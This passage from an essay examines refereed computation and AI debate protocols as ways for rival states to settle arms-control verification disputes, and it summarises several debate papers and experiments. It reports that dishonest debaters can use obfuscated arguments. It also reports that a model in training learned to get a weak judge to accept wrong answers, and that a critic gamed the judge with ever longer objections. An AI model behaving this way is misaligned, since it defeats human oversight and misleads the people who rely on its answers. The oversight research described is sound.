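| 4 | 687,500 | Yes | 687,501 to 750,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 702,112 | Yes | 702,113 |

Both states now accept the total after entry 702,112 but disagree about the total after entry 702,113. The referee adds that entry itself and sees which state is right. Twenty rounds are enough for a million steps because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, and a billion steps would take only 30 rounds.

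One honest state is enough because all its totals are correct. Any total that both states accept must then be correct, including the one from which the referee does its single addition, so the referee's result matches the honest state's. The other state can invent totals as it goes along, but because it agreed at the start and disagrees at the end, there must be a step where it goes from a correct total to a false one. If both states lie in different ways, the referee exposes at least one of them, but the other's answer may also be false. If both tell the same lie, the referee has no dispute to settle.

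For programs that use a lot of memory, the states can exchange hashes of the memory's contents and reveal only the part that the disputed step uses. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype that handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), such protocols are simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover, and one is already in commercial use.

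Two states could use the method to check an AI model's search of satellite images. If they disagreed about the score of one tile, the referee could trace the dispute to a single multiplication. The states would have to agree on rounding rules first, because different chips can give slightly different results.

The referee can work even faster if one side writes out every intermediate result and the other points to a mistake. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a calculation of s elementary logical operations, the referee has to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. The proof assumes that both sides have unlimited computing power and that the honest one plays perfectly.

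### AI debate

No program can decide whether a radar is for early warning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue over such questions in short statements until a person can judge which is right. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal was meant for training AI systems too capable for people to supervise directly.

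In a debate about the Krasnoyarsk radar, the American system might have argued that the radar was for early warning, and the Soviet system that it tracked objects in space. The American system might then have replied that the antenna pointed too low for space tracking. If the Soviet system disputed the angle, the judge would only have to measure it in a photograph. If it instead accepted the angle but denied that a low antenna was unsuitable for tracking, the judge would need expertise in radar engineering to settle the debate.

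Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every question in *PSPACE*, the same class that interactive proofs cover. The theorem assumes a fast judge that makes no mistakes and debaters that play perfectly with unlimited computing power. When the judges are people, the proposal depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as a question for experiments.

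*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that interactive proofs with a single prover no longer cover the whole class of problems when some steps depend on human judgment, which nobody can write down as a formula. Having two debaters compete gets around this limit, although *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that one prover is enough for some computations of this type.

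The 2023 paper also drops the assumption of unlimited computing power for the honest side. In *doubly-efficient debate*, one debater writes out its whole argument and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing than the argument itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of questions for human judges does not grow with the argument's length. The theorem has four main assumptions:

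- The argument can be written out in full, in steps that a person could check.
- Both debaters can predict how people would judge each step.
- Each debater can question a separate copy of the other that has not seen the rest of the debate.
- People always give the same answer to the same question.

A second theorem allows human answers to vary, provided that small changes in them cannot add up to a different conclusion. It guarantees the right result only 60 per cent of the time, so the debate has to be repeated. If followed exactly, the published protocol would need about 20 million human opinions on a disputed step, even if the conclusion were no more sensitive than the individual answers. The theorem therefore shows how the number of opinions required grows, but it is not a reliable guide to how many a treaty would need.

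### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

If the debaters do not write everything out, a dishonest one can exploit the gaps. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, in *Debate update*. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two statements is false but cannot tell which.

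Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. They found that people debating physics questions could often build one, and that judges could not reliably tell it from an honest argument that was long and complicated. The same could happen in a treaty dispute. Suppose a state supports its plutonium account with 10,000 measurement records, five of them false. Its rival learns from a defector that 8 kilograms are missing, but not which records hide the loss. If the rival has to challenge one record, it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of picking a false one.

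*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's role. The first debater, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller ones. The second, the *estimator*, only gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. To win, the prover must show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low.

Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and the prover gains little. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 percentage point.

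The theorem guarantees that an honest prover can win if it can answer every smaller question and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot cause a large doubt about the whole. An honest estimator can beat false arguments even when they are unstable, but only on average over many questions. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows very fast with the number of smaller claims. The first version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, since corrected with a new definition of stability.

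In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these limits. In its protocol, the second debater either picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, or shows that the argument is too fragile. Suppose two states agree that a seismic event was an earthquake if most of 99 stations recorded earthquake-like signals, and one state says that 66 did. If fewer than half actually recorded such signals, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, and a random pick has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26 per cent) of finding one. If the state had said 50 stations, a single false claim could change the result, and its rival could win by pointing this out.

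The smaller claims can be divided again in the same way. Three levels of 99 claims produce 970,299 end points, but each random path has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one, so 191 paths give a 95 per cent chance of exposing a lie. This holds for every false claim, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking for answers can do substantially better.

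Fragile claims are common in arms control. If a state declares 1,549 warheads under a limit of 1,550, it can hide a violation by leaving two off the list. The claim that a state has no secret plant is false if even one exists, so debate does not solve the problem of proving there is no secret activity.

### What the experiments found

Debate has worked best when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI systems argue about a text that the judge could not read, and debate helped weaker judges find the right answer. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates in which the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Those judges were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone.

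Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair as judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of rebuttal did not improve the results.

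*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used people and AI models as judges. Each judge chose between two statements about a scientific or technological topic, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
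| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People who heard a single adviser instead of a debate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that. People improved, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin and is too low to support an accusation under a treaty. Newer models would probably judge better, but a treaty needs a small judge that both sides can examine, and the smallest models did badly.

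Judges also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved 369 human judges 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

AI systems can learn such tricks in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 per cent. But the critic helped only when the researchers limited the length of its critiques. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections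 and won almost every time.

### Rival states as debaters

In most of these experiments, both debaters were copies of one model and were opponents only because of how the researchers rewarded them. Rival states have real reasons to expose each other's mistakes, but they should still have to state their full positions before the debate begins. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about a handwritten digit before a judge that could see only six pixels, chosen by the debaters. The judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time when the dishonest side had to name its false answer in advance, but the dishonest side did much better when it could change its answer during the debate.

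Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Secret evidence creates this problem in arms control. A debate about the range of Russia's 9M729 missile would soon have turned to American flight data, which the United States would not release. Refereed computation has the same problem, since a state cannot repeat a calculation on data it cannot see. For calculations, a zero-knowledge proof can replace the debate. For questions of judgment, both AI systems could argue inside a sealed facility that releases only the ruling. The state that owns the data would want to erase the rival state's system afterwards, and the rival would worry that its system might be copied first.

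A neutral agency such as the IAEA has an easier task. *Achieving Privacy in Verifiable Computation with Multiple Servers* presents protocols that keep an input private while several outside computers process it. The IAEA could use similar protocols to borrow computing power from two states without revealing its inspection data to either.

**Unequal strength.** A much stronger system may be able to tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Developers avoid this by using the same model on both sides, but states are unlikely to share their best models. In refereed computation the gap hardly matters, because a state only needs enough computing power to repeat the calculation. In AI debate, the treaty could require the claimant to write out its full argument, as in doubly-efficient debate. The weaker state could also use the random picks of Li and colleagues, which work without knowing where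 the flaw is. Prover-estimator debate would suit the weaker state badly, because the estimator needs more computing power than the prover.

Both states may want to hide the same fact, and if neither side raises it, the judge will never hear of it. In the test ban talks, for example, the nuclear powers had reason not to discuss their secret experiments in front of states without nuclear weapons. A third debater, run by an international agency or another state, would help, because refereed computation needs only one honest participant, however many others there are. It would need access to the evidence, which the two rivals might refuse.

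Two governments can inspect a judge that only adds two numbers, but not a neural network that rules on radar engineering. Either government might suspect the other of training the network to favour its side, or of finding phrases that sway the network. Giving each state its own AI judge and requiring both to agree would guard against favouritism, but less well against ordinary errors. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three small models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, against 89.55 per cent for the best single model, because the top models make mostly the same mistakes.

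A panel of people from both countries and some neutral ones would be easier to accept. Its members could vote separately, since discussion after the debate added nothing in the experiments of Carro and colleagues. Strict length limits on the arguments would leave less room for rhetoric. The panel should also be free to rule that the evidence is inconclusive, or each side will have a reason to press weak arguments.

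The parties could combine the two types of judge. The systems would argue until they reached a point that the small referee could decide, such as a sum or a distance, and its ruling would be binding. If they ended on a question of judgment instead, the panel would give an opinion, and the joint commission would receive it with the full record of the debate. The two governments would at least know which question they disagreed about, and inspectors could look for evidence on it.
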